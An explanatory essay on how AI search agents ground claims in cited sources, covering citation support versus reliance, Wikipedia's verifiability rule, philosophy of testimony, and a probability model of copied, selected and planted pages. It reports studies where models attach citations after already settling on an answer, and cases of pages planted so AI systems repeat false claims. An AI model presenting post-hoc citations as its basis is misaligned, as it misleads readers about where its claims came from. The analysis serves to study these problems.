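# Provenance and truth when AI agents ground claims in sources

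## What it means to ground a claim in a source

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that runs searches, reads the results, and perhaps searches again before it writes an answer. The companies that sell such agents, and many of the people who use them at work, want each factual claim in the answer to link to a document that supports it. This rule is called a grounding requirement. It gives the answer some provenance, meaning a record of where a claim came from and who passed it on. The rule is based on the assumption that people can trust a claim with a source more than a claim without one.

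A grounding requirement concerns whether a document supports a sentence, while the reader usually cares whether the sentence is true. A document can support a sentence without showing that it is true. This happens when many pages repeat a claim that doesn't trace back to any original observation, document or decision, when a trusted source is wrong, and when someone has published a page specifically so that AI systems will repeat it. How useful a citation is, in these cases and in ordinary ones, depends on exactly what it establishes.

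### From question to linked answer

A language model on its own answers from what it stored in its parameters during training. It has no document to link to, and early chatbots commonly made up titles, authors and web addresses when users asked for references. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents that match the question and passes their text to the model along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. An agent repeats this process in a loop and writes its own search queries.

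*Web search tool*, Anthropic's 2026 documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, describes how a model searches the web and answers with citations. The model first decides whether to search. It searches for news, prices and other things that may have changed since its training, but by default it answers questions about established facts, mathematics or basic science without searching. If it searches, it writes a query, Anthropic's servers run it and return results, and the model reads them and can search again. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison takes ten or more. In newer versions, the model also writes code to filter the results, so only part of what the search found reaches it. It then writes the answer and cites its sources.

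The documentation uses Claude Shannon's birth date as its worked example. The query returns a Wikipedia page, and the answer gives 30 April 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, with a link and a snippet from the page's first sentence. The snippet, as printed, includes the date but ends before any birthplace, so a reader who wants to check Petoskey has to open the page.

Whether a citation can show where a claim came from depends partly on when the system adds it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that write the whole answer first and then search for documents that agree with it. Other systems read documents before writing but still find their citations in a separate search afterwards. In both cases, the citations can't record how the model reached its answer. If a model instead writes the text and citations together, with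 the documents in its context, the citations may show where the claims came from, but this isn't guaranteed.

Anthropic's feature for citing documents that a developer supplies works in this last way. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, software splits each document into sentences, the model outputs short pointers to sentences as it writes, and the software turns the pointers into quoted passages with their exact position. The quotations therefore come from the document, which should rule out invented ones, but the model still selects which sentences to point at. In the sample code, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and carries a note from the developer, "This is a trustworthy document," which the procedure does not test.

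### Who asks for grounding, and why

Product makers most often say they ground claims in sources so that users can check them. Anthropic (2025) announced its citation feature under the heading "Trust by verification". It also promises citations in every response that draws on web search, so that users can verify the information themselves. OpenAI tells developers in *Citation Formatting* that reliable citations "build trust and help readers verify the accuracy of responses". Elsewhere in its documentation, it says that an interface displaying web results "must show inline citations as prominent, clickable links". Microsoft describes web search as a way to "ground responses" in real-time information from the public web, so its aim is to keep responses current as much as to make them checkable.

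Customers also ask for citations. In Anthropic's announcement, Jake Heller, who heads the legal assistant CoCounsel at Thomson Reuters, said that the product "needs to cite its work" if practising attorneys are to trust it. Endex, which makes an agent for financial firms, reported that source hallucinations and formatting problems fell from 10% to 0% after it adopted the feature. Both statements are testimonials from a product launch, and the Endex figure measures bad references, not false claims.

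In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that the open question for AI agents that carry out scientific work is now the broader one of whether anyone can verify what an agent produces. Of the 24 systems they examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider needs to reproduce a run. They also warn that neither search nor a model's criticism of its own drafts guarantees an independent check of a citation.

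A link to a source makes it possible to check a claim. It gives a reader who doesn't follow it a reason to believe the claim only if someone else checks, or if the process that produces the links seldom lets a bad claim through. Several of these documents use "trust" and "verify" together as though one implied the other.

### Four questions about one citation

Faced with a sentence and its link, a reader can ask four things:

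- Support: does the cited source contain the claim, in the same words or in others?
- Reliance: did the model use the source to reach the claim, or attach it afterwards?
- Source accuracy: how often are the source's statements on this subject true?
- Truth: is the claim true?

Researchers don't use consistent terms for support and reliance. Many use "citation faithfulness" to mean reliance, and some use it to mean support. Wallat and colleagues criticize this inconsistency and reserve the term for a citation that both supports the claim and had a causal effect on it. Using the separate words "support" and "reliance" avoids the confusion and also covers the case where a model took its claim from a page but misread it.

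Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with the capital of Germany. Suppose a model has two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the document supports the answer and the model relied on it. If the model instead answered from training and then looked for a document that agreed, the document still supports the answer, but the model didn't rely on it. Both produce the same answer with the same link, so nobody can tell the cases apart by reading.

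To test whether a model cites the documents it used, researchers alter the documents. Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, a model Cohere trained specifically for RAG, and pasted it into a document that the model had judged relevant but not cited. Then they asked again. The phrase adds no evidence, so a model that cites what it used should not change its citation. Command R+ cited the altered document 57% of the time, compared with 12% when they pasted the phrase into a random document.

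In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller open model with stricter scoring. They found lower rates, between 9% and 15% on three sets of questions about Wikipedia material and 3% on a set drawn from other web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. When they copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still there. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall.

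These percentages don't include every citation made without relying on the source, because the test detects only citations that move when the researchers insert text designed to attract them. The model may still have added other citations after settling on its answer. Wallat and colleagues also concede that the test assumes the inserted text doesn't otherwise change the model's internal workings.

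If a document supports a claim, whether the model relied on it hardly matters to someone who only wants to check that Berlin is the capital of Germany, because the document is real and it agrees. Reliance matters more on contested subjects. If the model had its answer before it looked, the citation shows only that at least one document agreed, and the model may have passed over others that disagreed. Correcting the document would not correct the answer either.

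### "According to P, s"

For support there is a formal definition. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, call it Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. It starts from a standalone proposition *s*, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once a time *t* is given. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies, because the date fixes its meaning. "He was 25 years old" does not, because nobody can tell who he is. The pair (*s*, *t*) meets the AIS standard if and only if two conditions hold:

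1. Along with *s*, the system provides a set of parts *P* of some body of material *K*, for instance one paragraph out of all of Wikipedia.
2. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*", reading *s* as of time *t*.

When a sentence depends on an earlier conversation, evaluators apply the test to its full meaning in that context, so they read "he was 25 years old" as a sentence about Harrison and a particular album.

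In the main example, *P* is a paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The proposition is that he was 25 when the album came out. The paragraph does not give his age, so the hearer has to subtract. The definition permits this. It also permits adding the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, provided the hearer knows which films make up the trilogy. Whether a source supports a claim is therefore a judgement, and two careful people can differ over it, though Rashkin and colleagues report moderate to high agreement among the annotators they trained.

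Because the statement includes the words "according to", a hearer who affirms it vouches only for what the paragraph contains, not for Harrison's age. Had the paragraph given his birth year as 1940, the claim that he was 28 would have passed just as easily. A text can therefore get a perfect AIS score and still be full of errors. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that they avoid "absolute judgments" of factuality, leave source quality to complementary measures, and assume that a working system may select its sources for trustworthiness.

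### Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia drew a similar line for human writers. The Wikipedian's *Verifiability and Truth* quotes the former opening paragraph of Wikipedia's verifiability policy, which set the threshold for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth". Readers had to be able to check that a reliable source had already published the material, whether or not editors believed it.

The rule gave editors a question they could settle even when they disagreed about what was true. *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay by a Wikipedia contributor, explains that editors could not add material merely because they believed it, nor remove a source's view merely because they disagreed with it. Verifiability was necessary for including a claim, but not sufficient. The essay grants that the rule spares editors many fights, but objects that reliable sources print errors and the encyclopedia repeats them.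 It proposes that editors look up a source's own sources and search for sources that oppose it.

By April 2024 the slogan had moved from the main text of Wikipedia's verifiability policy to a footnote that records the former wording. The policy now opens with the rule that a reliable source must have published a fact before editors add it, however sure they are of it. The substance is much the same, but the new wording no longer sets verifiability against truth, a contrast that could make the encyclopedia sound indifferent to whether its articles were right.

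Unlike AIS, the Wikipedia rule also screens sources. A source must "directly support" the material and have a reputation for checking facts. Most blogs and social media posts fail this test, as does Wikipedia itself, which its editors may not cite as evidence for other facts. Anthropic's Shannon example would break that rule. An agent with open web access has no such screen unless its developer adds one, for instance by listing the websites it may or may not use.

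### One wrong date

A small error shows how the four questions differ. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times report, covers the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the AI Overview gave 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death. The start-up Oumi found the error in an audit.

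The answer included three links. One led to a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella had posted photographs of a visit, with no opening date. Another led to a travel blog that was inexact about the opening. Neither supports 1987. The third led to a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987, so whether it supports 1987 depends on how much of the page counts as *P*. A careful hearer would affirm "According to *P*, the museum dates from 1987" if *P* is only the passage with 1987, but not if *P* is the whole page.

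The links don't show whether the model relied on Wikipedia for 1987 or got it from training. Google could find out by deleting the passage containing 1987 from the model's input and running the question again.

The source is inaccurate in at least one place, because it gives two years for one event. That casts doubt on its other dates but is little evidence about the rest of the page. Marley's daughter may well know the right year, but her page did not give it. The claim itself is false. Jamaica's Daily Gleaner settles the question with a report of the opening published the day after it happened, which the AI Overview did not link. The report is also only a source, but it deserves more weight because it was written so close to the event. Philosophers of testimony, who study how we learn from what others say or write, have argued over why closeness should count.

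A claim can be true or false whether or not its source supports it. The Star's article describes two false claims, one unsupported and one supported. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's system answered that there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him. The journalist Thomas Germain wrote a blog post about winning a hot-dog eating championship that he had invented, and a day later Google's answer cited the victory. A grounding requirement that worked perfectly would eliminate the unsupported claims in the lower row of the table below, but not the claim about Germain's victory, which is in the upper row because his blog post supports it.

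| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The cited source supports it | George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The cited paragraph gives his birth date and the release date. | Thomas Germain won a hot-dog eating championship in South Dakota. The cited blog post reports the win, but he made the contest up. |
| The cited source does not support it | Berlin is the capital of Germany. The cited document only praises the city's nightlife. | There is no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The cited website lists him. |

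## What philosophy says a source can give a believer

Philosophers call it testimony when a person learns something because someone else said or wrote it. Testimony includes evidence in court, newspaper reports, a doctor's diagnosis and a stranger's directions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018) quotes David Hume's view that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful" than reasoning from other people's reports. Most philosophers accept that people gain knowledge this way, but they disagree about what gives a hearer the right to believe a speaker, and so about what a citation can add to a claim.

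The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* starts from two cases. In one, a friend who is a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night. In the other, a stranger tells you the same thing, and you have no evidence for or against his reliability. Believing the friend is clearly justified, but believing the stranger may not be. An agent that opens an unfamiliar web page is usually in the second situation, with no evidence about whether the source is reliable.

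### Reasons first, or trust first

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. The hearer must also have no unanswered reason for doubt, which philosophers call a defeater. The view goes back to Hume, and Elizabeth Fricker has defended it in recent decades. It reduces belief in testimony to things people do anyway, namely hearing the words, remembering how often such reports turned out true, and inferring that this one probably is too.

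Non-reductionists think people don't need positive reasons to believe what others tell them. People have a presumptive right to believe it, and lose that right only when they have reason for doubt. Thomas Reid held this view in the eighteenth century, and C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge are among its modern defenders. Reid compared testimony with perception. People trust their eyes without first proving that their eyes are reliable. He thought God or nature had also made people inclined to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker is untrustworthy.

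Coady objects that nobody can get the reasons reductionists require. To find out whether Alice usually tells the truth, a hearer might ask Bill. To check Bill, the hearer might ask Carly, and to check Carly, the hearer has to go back to Alice or ask someone new. Checking first-hand would avoid this problem, but nobody has the time or resources to check more than a small part of what they believe about history, medicine or biology. If reductionism is right, people are rarely justified in believing what others tell them.

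One reply, which Fricker favours, is to ask only for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular subject and occasion. Testimony is too mixed for a single verdict, since your friends are probably excellent authorities on their own taste in music and poorer ones on politics. If a friend says he has a new puppy, you can go and look, and after a few such checks you have a record that doesn't depend on anyone else's word. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman suggests, without pressing the point, that even small children may have more evidence than Coady allows. A child can usually see the cat an adult is talking about, and can see that the adult sees it too, so the child learns early that people tend to talk about things they are in a position to know.

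This local version of reductionism has trouble explaining the case of a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel. The traveller seems justified in following the directions but has almost no evidence about the stranger. Tim Kenyon replies that the context can supply evidence, even when the hearer knows very little about the speaker.

Critics charge that non-reductionism permits gullibility. In Fricker's example, a reader finds a post by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. On the non-reductionist view, the reader has a right to believe the post because they have no reason to doubt it, but believing it seems irresponsible. In Jennifer Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook containing a report, in what looks like English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. Nothing counts against the report, but it would be irrational to believe it.

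Some non-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, reply that hearers must also stay alert enough to notice any signs of trouble. How much this helps depends on how good people are at noticing such signs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites psychological research on both sides. Lackey prefers a hybrid view, in which the hearer needs some positive reasons, but they can be weak if the speaker is reliable.

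### What an agent may believe on an unknown page

These philosophers wrote about people, but their views lead to different rules for an agent. A local reductionist would want the agent to have reasons for trusting this site on this subject, and those reasons couldn't all come from other sites. An agent has few such reasons. It can redo a calculation, run published code or notice that two dates conflict, but it can't go and look at the puppy. For most claims, a strictly reductionist agent would report only that a page contains them, without endorsing them. Rashkin and colleagues define support with a report of this kind, "According to *P*, *s*".

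A non-reductionist would let the agent accept the page unless something counted against it. A grounding requirement works in roughly this way when nobody screens the sources. But Reid's argument for presumptive trust fits the web badly. He relied on a natural human tendency to tell the truth, and someone who publishes a page so that AI systems will repeat it is not acting on that tendency. The agent's protection then depends mostly on its own alertness to evidence against the page.

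Shun Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, works out how much alertness can achieve. Suppose a source's statements are true with probability *a*. Suppose also that the recipient judges each statement correctly with probability *b*, believing the true ones and ignoring the false ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a statement the recipient believes is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

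If the source is right 60% of the time and the recipient judges correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the resulting beliefs are true. Iizuka is writing about people who read chatbot answers, but the same calculation applies to an agent reading web pages. If the agent judges no better than a coin toss, the figure stays at 60%. If false pages look more convincing than true ones and the agent judges correctly only 30% of the time, the figure falls to 39%, and the agent would do better to believe everything. Iizuka points out that a real filter can respond only to features that tend to go with truth. Someone who plants a false page can copy those features.

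### The teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Philosophers also disagree about whether a source must know something before others can learn it from that source. According to the transmission view, testimony only passes knowledge along, so a hearer can know something on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it, much as people can remember only what they once knew.

In "What is Transmission*?" (2015), John Greco asks what would make the transmission of knowledge special. Its defenders think it relieves the hearer of the usual work of finding out. When a doctor tells a patient that his lab results are negative, the patient comes to know it by being told. When a used-car salesman says that a car has had one owner and no accidents, the buyer still has to check, even if the salesman knows it's true and is being honest. On this account, a link to a page relieves the reader of that work only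 if the page is more like the doctor than the salesman, and the form of a citation doesn't show which it is.

Lackey's best-known case against the transmission view involves Stella, a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks on evolution and doesn't believe them. She nevertheless tells her fourth-grade pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Stella doesn't believe the claim, so she doesn't know it, but her pupils seem to come to know it. If so, testimony can give listeners knowledge that the speaker lacks.

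A defender of transmission could answer that the knowledge came from the people who wrote the textbooks and passed through Stella unchanged. Either way, the pupils depend on the textbooks and hardly at all on Stella's own beliefs. This matters for language models, which may have no beliefs. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that these models can reliably transmit information that others have justified, though they have no reflective justification of their own. If Stella's pupils can learn from her, a model's lack of belief doesn't by itself stop its readers from learning, as long as the answer has a sound basis.

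Another of Lackey's cases shows that a source with better standing can be wrong while one with worse standing is right. Eyal, a highly reliable eye doctor, tells his patient Persia that her drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours, but this time he is wrong. Persia irrationally ignores him, walks out, sees a badger in the parking lot and later tells a friend about it. She should not have trusted her eyes after his warning, but her report is true. An agent that ranked the two by standing would repeat Eyal's error and leave out Persia's accurate report.

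Such a ranking can still be worth having, because Eyal will be right more often over a year, but it can't settle an individual claim. Goldberg makes a similar point with the example of Wilma, who has good reason to trust her friend Fred. One day Fred invents a story that Barney spent the day at a conference, and by chance Barney did. Wilma believes Fred on the same evidence as on any other day, and her belief is true, but Goldberg denies that she knows it. A citation to Fred would look the same whether he had seen Barney there or made the story up.

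### Choosing between experts

Presumptive trust gives no guidance when sources contradict each other. As Goldman points out, a hearer may start with a right to believe each of two experts but can't reasonably believe both. He lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use to choose:

- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
- agreement from other experts
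- appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thinks these can give a layperson good reasons to trust one expert more than another. Neil Levy (2024) replies in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that only an expert can apply any of them properly in a lasting dispute. An agent can collect this evidence much faster than a layperson but often has no better way to interpret it.

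A layperson usually can't assess the technical premises of an expert's argument, so Goldman suggests watching how experts debate each other. If one answers every objection and the other never does, that is some sign that the first has greater expertise. He warns that quickness and polish can mislead, and Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert who isn't also skilled at debate. An agent that can follow the technical argument may do better by judging it directly. Otherwise it can judge only the performance, which may mislead because fluent text is easy to produce.

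Agreement among sources is the easiest evidence for an agent to count, but it is also easy to misread. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds nothing to his word, just as the fourth and fifth people to repeat a rumour add nothing to it. Whether agreement adds support depends on whether the others would have noticed if the claim were false, which the next section quantifies. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his proof of it makes an illegitimate assumption. Levy objects on more practical grounds that scientists rightly depend on one another all the time, so telling healthy dependence from groupthink takes detailed knowledge of the field. An agent that finds twelve pages in agreement would need to know how each writer came to the claim, and few pages record that.

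Credentials are also quick to look up, but both sides of a lasting dispute usually have them. Levy cites Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of campaigners spreading doubt about established science. Asking other experts to rate the rivals doesn't help much either, because a layperson who can't tell which expert to trust probably can't tell which rater to trust.

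A source's interests are a more promising guide to its reliability. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An agent can easily read a funding statement and give a study less weight if its funder has an interest in the result. But this works only for declared interests, and people who plant sources have good reason not to declare theirs. A bias shared by a whole field is even harder to detect.

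Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A layperson in 2000 couldn't work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will see whether it happens. An expert who repeatedly gets such things right in advance deserves trust on questions that laypeople can't yet check. Levy accepts that this sometimes works but thinks it covers less than it seems. If your new brake pads work, you know your mechanic is good at fitting them, but you still don't know whether you needed them.

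An agent could in principle compile track records from old forecasts and later outcomes, although it would usually learn the outcomes from other documents. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) studies a simpler situation, in which the model is given a track record, which it wouldn't have for an unknown website. Models read a twenty-week log of two informants, Oren and Teo, and then have to state how many weeks each was right and which of them they would ask.

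Levy concludes that people use Goldman's criteria only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. Whether they end up with more good sources or more bad ones therefore depends on which kind they started with. An agent starts with the sources its training has led it to treat as reputable, along with any sites its developer has approved. If those sources are bad, more searching may not correct the problem.

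### The regress of citations

Coady's problem with Alice, Bill and Carly has a counterpart for citations. If a reader asks why anyone should trust the agent and the agent gives a link, the reader can ask the same about the linked page, and then about any work cited in its footnotes. The chain may end with someone who saw the event or took the measurement, loop back to an earlier page, or run out. Each link only identifies whose word the reader would be taking, which is not itself a reason to believe the claim.

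This argument shows that a citation can't justify a claim on its own, but the new question may be much easier to answer than the old one. A reader can easily see why a newspaper report from the day after Bob Marley's museum opened deserves some weight, but has little hope of finding out why a model's training led it to give one year for the opening and not another. Levy's account of trust likewise suggests that a citation lets people apply the trust they already have in a newspaper to a sentence from an agent they know nothing about, whether or not that trust is well placed.

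The best defence of provenance is based on what people can do once they know where a claim came from, and it holds whether or not the source is right.

A source can give a believer someone to hold responsible. Many philosophers, including Fricker, hold that a person who tells others something is answerable for its truth. A named author can explain, correct or retract a claim, and can lose readers for getting it wrong. This gives honest authors a reason to take care, but it does little to deter someone who publishes under a false name and can start again under another.

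A believer who can find the source of a claim can also look for evidence against it. Goldman describes sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe him. Then you open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded and facing away from the road. You could discover this only because you could find the speaker.

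Tracing claims back to their evidence can also reveal that two sources agree on a conclusion their combined evidence doesn't support. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two detectives each say that exactly one person stole the curry from a restaurant. One has excellent evidence that it was Steph alone, and the other has excellent evidence that it was Seth alone. Taken together, their evidence doesn't support the conclusion that there was a single thief at all. Citing both detectives would make that conclusion look stronger, but a reader who checked both citations would have less reason to believe it.

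Finally, people can withdraw a belief when its source turns out to be wrong, but this is hard if they have forgotten where the belief came from. Language models may have a similar problem. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than it preserves who said something, where it came from or what counted against it. If so, a model answering from training cannot reliably connect a retraction to the claims it undermines. A stored citation would supply that connection, though it works fully only if the model relied on the cited source and did not add the citation afterwards.

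All of these benefits depend on somebody following the chain of sources. In *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) argue that public claims rest on chains of testimony, inference, certification and unspoken trust, and that people exploit the commitments that normally make such claims trustworthy. They propose ways to audit these chains. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also call for technical systems to record provenance, but they require agents to demonstrate competence and be open to falsification as well. That seems right, because every link in a chain can be wrong even when the record of it is complete.

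### Whether a language model testifies at all

The discussion so far has treated the agent as a hearer of web pages and a speaker to its user. Many philosophers deny that it can be a speaker in the sense testimony requires. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (*Social Epistemology*), identifies three assumptions behind the denial: a testifier must have intentions, must be open to judgement as rational and responsible, and must be something people can trust in the full sense, where trust can be betrayed. Lackey reserves testimony for persons. Goldberg observes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of it, not the computer. Fricker calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", though she accepts that learning an announcement is recorded doesn't undermine a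 passenger's reason to believe it.

If a model isn't a testifier, it may be an instrument, like a thermometer. Iizuka describes Ernest Sosa's view that a person may believe an instrument if it is reliable and the person has some non-arbitrary ground for assuming so, such as a history of good readings. The comparison is difficult because models, unlike thermometers, produce sentences. Iizuka proposes classifying beliefs by how the user treats the output. A user treats the model as a testifier by taking its answer at face value, and as an instrument by interpreting the answer, as one reads a clock that may be a little off.

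The most direct argument against AI testimony concerns assertion, the act of putting something forward as true. Butlin and Viebahn (*AI assertion*, *Ergo*, 2025) argue that for a system to make assertions, its outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people it deals with must be able to impose sanctions on it. They think that models that developers have tuned for "groundedness" or correctness may meet the first condition but still fail the second. Grounding can therefore make a model's output more like a description of the world without making the model answerable for it.

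Williams and Bayne argue in *Chatting with Bots* (*Inquiry*, 2024) that philosophers should take seriously the idea that chatbots can make assertions, though they grant that the objections are weighty. Several philosophers assign responsibility for a chatbot's statements to its owners, but *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that users can't make sense of a conversation without attributing the statements to the chatbot itself. Freiman suggests a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a machine generates without direct human involvement and that people experience much as they would a human's.

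*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the view that a chatbot's sentences have meanings and can be true or false, and sets aside whether the chatbot itself means anything by them. A reader can therefore ask whether a source supports a sentence, and whether the sentence is true, without first deciding whether the chatbot meant anything by it.

The dispute does affect what else the reader should ask for. A reader who sees the agent as an instrument should care most about test results that show how often its answers and citations have proved correct. A reader who wants testimony needs someone who will answer for the claim. If the agent accurately repeats a page, that page's author can do so, but if it combines several pages into a conclusion that none of them contains, no author has asserted that conclusion.

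Human groups do this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a United Nations commission on population whose report contained findings that none of its members had believed, or had evidence for, until they read it. The commission could still answer for its report. When an agent synthesizes an answer, the closest equivalent to the commission is the company that runs the agent or the person who passes the answer on.

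## A probability model of copied, selected and planted sources

Most sources fall between fully independent witnesses and the followers of Goldman's guru, whose agreement adds nothing. Some also have a stake in the claim. Bayes' rule shows how strongly their agreement supports the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Owen, Sobel and Goldman with using this kind of analysis to explain how a hearer can get good reasons to believe a speaker.

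The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)*

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For example, an agent might give a claim a probability of 20% before it searches, which is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. It then opens a page that asserts the claim. The page's source asserts such claims with probability 0.8 when they are true and 0.2 when they are false, and otherwise denies them. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the new odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is a probability of 50%.

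The table applies the rule to other cases. The last column is x/(x + 1), where x is 0.25 times the ratio. For three independent reports, that is 16/17, or 94%. The starting figures are invented, so only the comparison between rows matters.

| What the agent finds | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% |
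| Three independent reports | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 64 | 94% |
| Three copies of one report | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% |
| Three reports, with an even chance that they are copies or independent | (0.8 + 0.512)/2 = 0.656 | (0.2 + 0.008)/2 = 0.104 | 6.3 | 61% |
| One page, when half of such pages assert the claim whatever the truth | (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 | (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| At least one agreeing page among 20 independent ones | 1 − 0.2²⁰ ≈ 1 | 1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.988 | 1.012 | 20.2% |

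### Copies and near-copies

Three independent reports are strong evidence for a claim because three sources would rarely make the same mistake. With three copies, the probability that the claim is true stays at 50%, because the copiers would have repeated the first report whether it was right or wrong.

An agent often can't tell whether the sources it has found are copies or independent. If the two are equally likely before it sees that the sources agree, the claim has a 61% chance of being true, which is much closer to the 50% for copies than to the 94% for independent sources. Copies always agree and independent sources often don't, so agreement raises the probability of copying, in this example from 50% to 75%.

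Reading the reports more closely may not show whether they are independent. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, imagines three analysts who predict that a firm will default, one from its accounts, one from bank payment data and one from interviews with suppliers. Three other analysts write different, detailed arguments, all based on the same credit-rating report. Bara proves that no method that uses only the analysts' reports can reliably distinguish the two situations, because identical reports can justify different conclusions depending on where they came from. In an experiment, Bara had a language model produce up to 32 reports from the same evidence, then combined them as if they were independent. The resulting ranges contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% with 32.

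Sources can also be partly dependent. Two reporters at the same press conference share the speaker's errors but not each other's mishearings. If the reports' errors are normally distributed and each pair has correlation *ρ*, then *k* reports are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5 independent ones, and a thousand are worth less than two.

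Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for true-or-false claims, using reports that are right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source provided as much evidence as three independent reports at a correlation of 0, 1.7 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and one at 1. An instruction to count each source once is therefore exactly right only for pure copies, where the correlation is 1, and discards some evidence in the other cases.

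Software can find copies by comparing texts, but only if the copier keeps most of the wording. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, linked 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the genuine copies they labelled came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. Their detector caught 92% of reprints they had cut the way an editor might, but none of the articles that three language models had reworded.

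Asking where each source got its information is more promising. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) grades agents on whether their cited sources go back to at least two "evidence roots", such as separate interviews or measurements. Medical reviewers similarly count studies rather than the papers that report them, as *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) explains.

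### Planted pages and selected pages

A planted page contains the claim whether or not the claim is true. If half the pages on a subject are planted, the likelihood ratio for one page drops from 4 to 1.5, and the probability of the claim rises to only 27%. The honest pages are as reliable as before, but the agent doesn't know whether the page it is reading is honest or planted.

Finding more pages may not help. Suppose there is an even chance that one person planted every page the agent finds, and that otherwise all the pages are honest and independent. Three agreeing pages then have a likelihood ratio of (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.512)/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.008) = 1.5, the same as one page. Ten agreeing pages have a ratio of only 1.1, which leaves the claim's probability at 22%. Ten honest sources that are each right 80% of the time would all assert a true claim only 11% of the time, so their complete agreement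 is mostly evidence of planting.

Honest pages can also mislead if the agent picks them for their conclusions. If a claim is false, an agent that looks through 20 independent pages still has a 98.8% chance of finding at least one that asserts it. If the agent reports only that it found such a page, the probability that the claim is true rises from 20% to just 20.2%. The same page would have raised it to 50% if the agent had chosen the page before knowing what it said. With five pages to choose from, the probability rises to 27%, and with two it rises to 40%. Systems that write an answer first and then search for a document that agrees with it select evidence this way.

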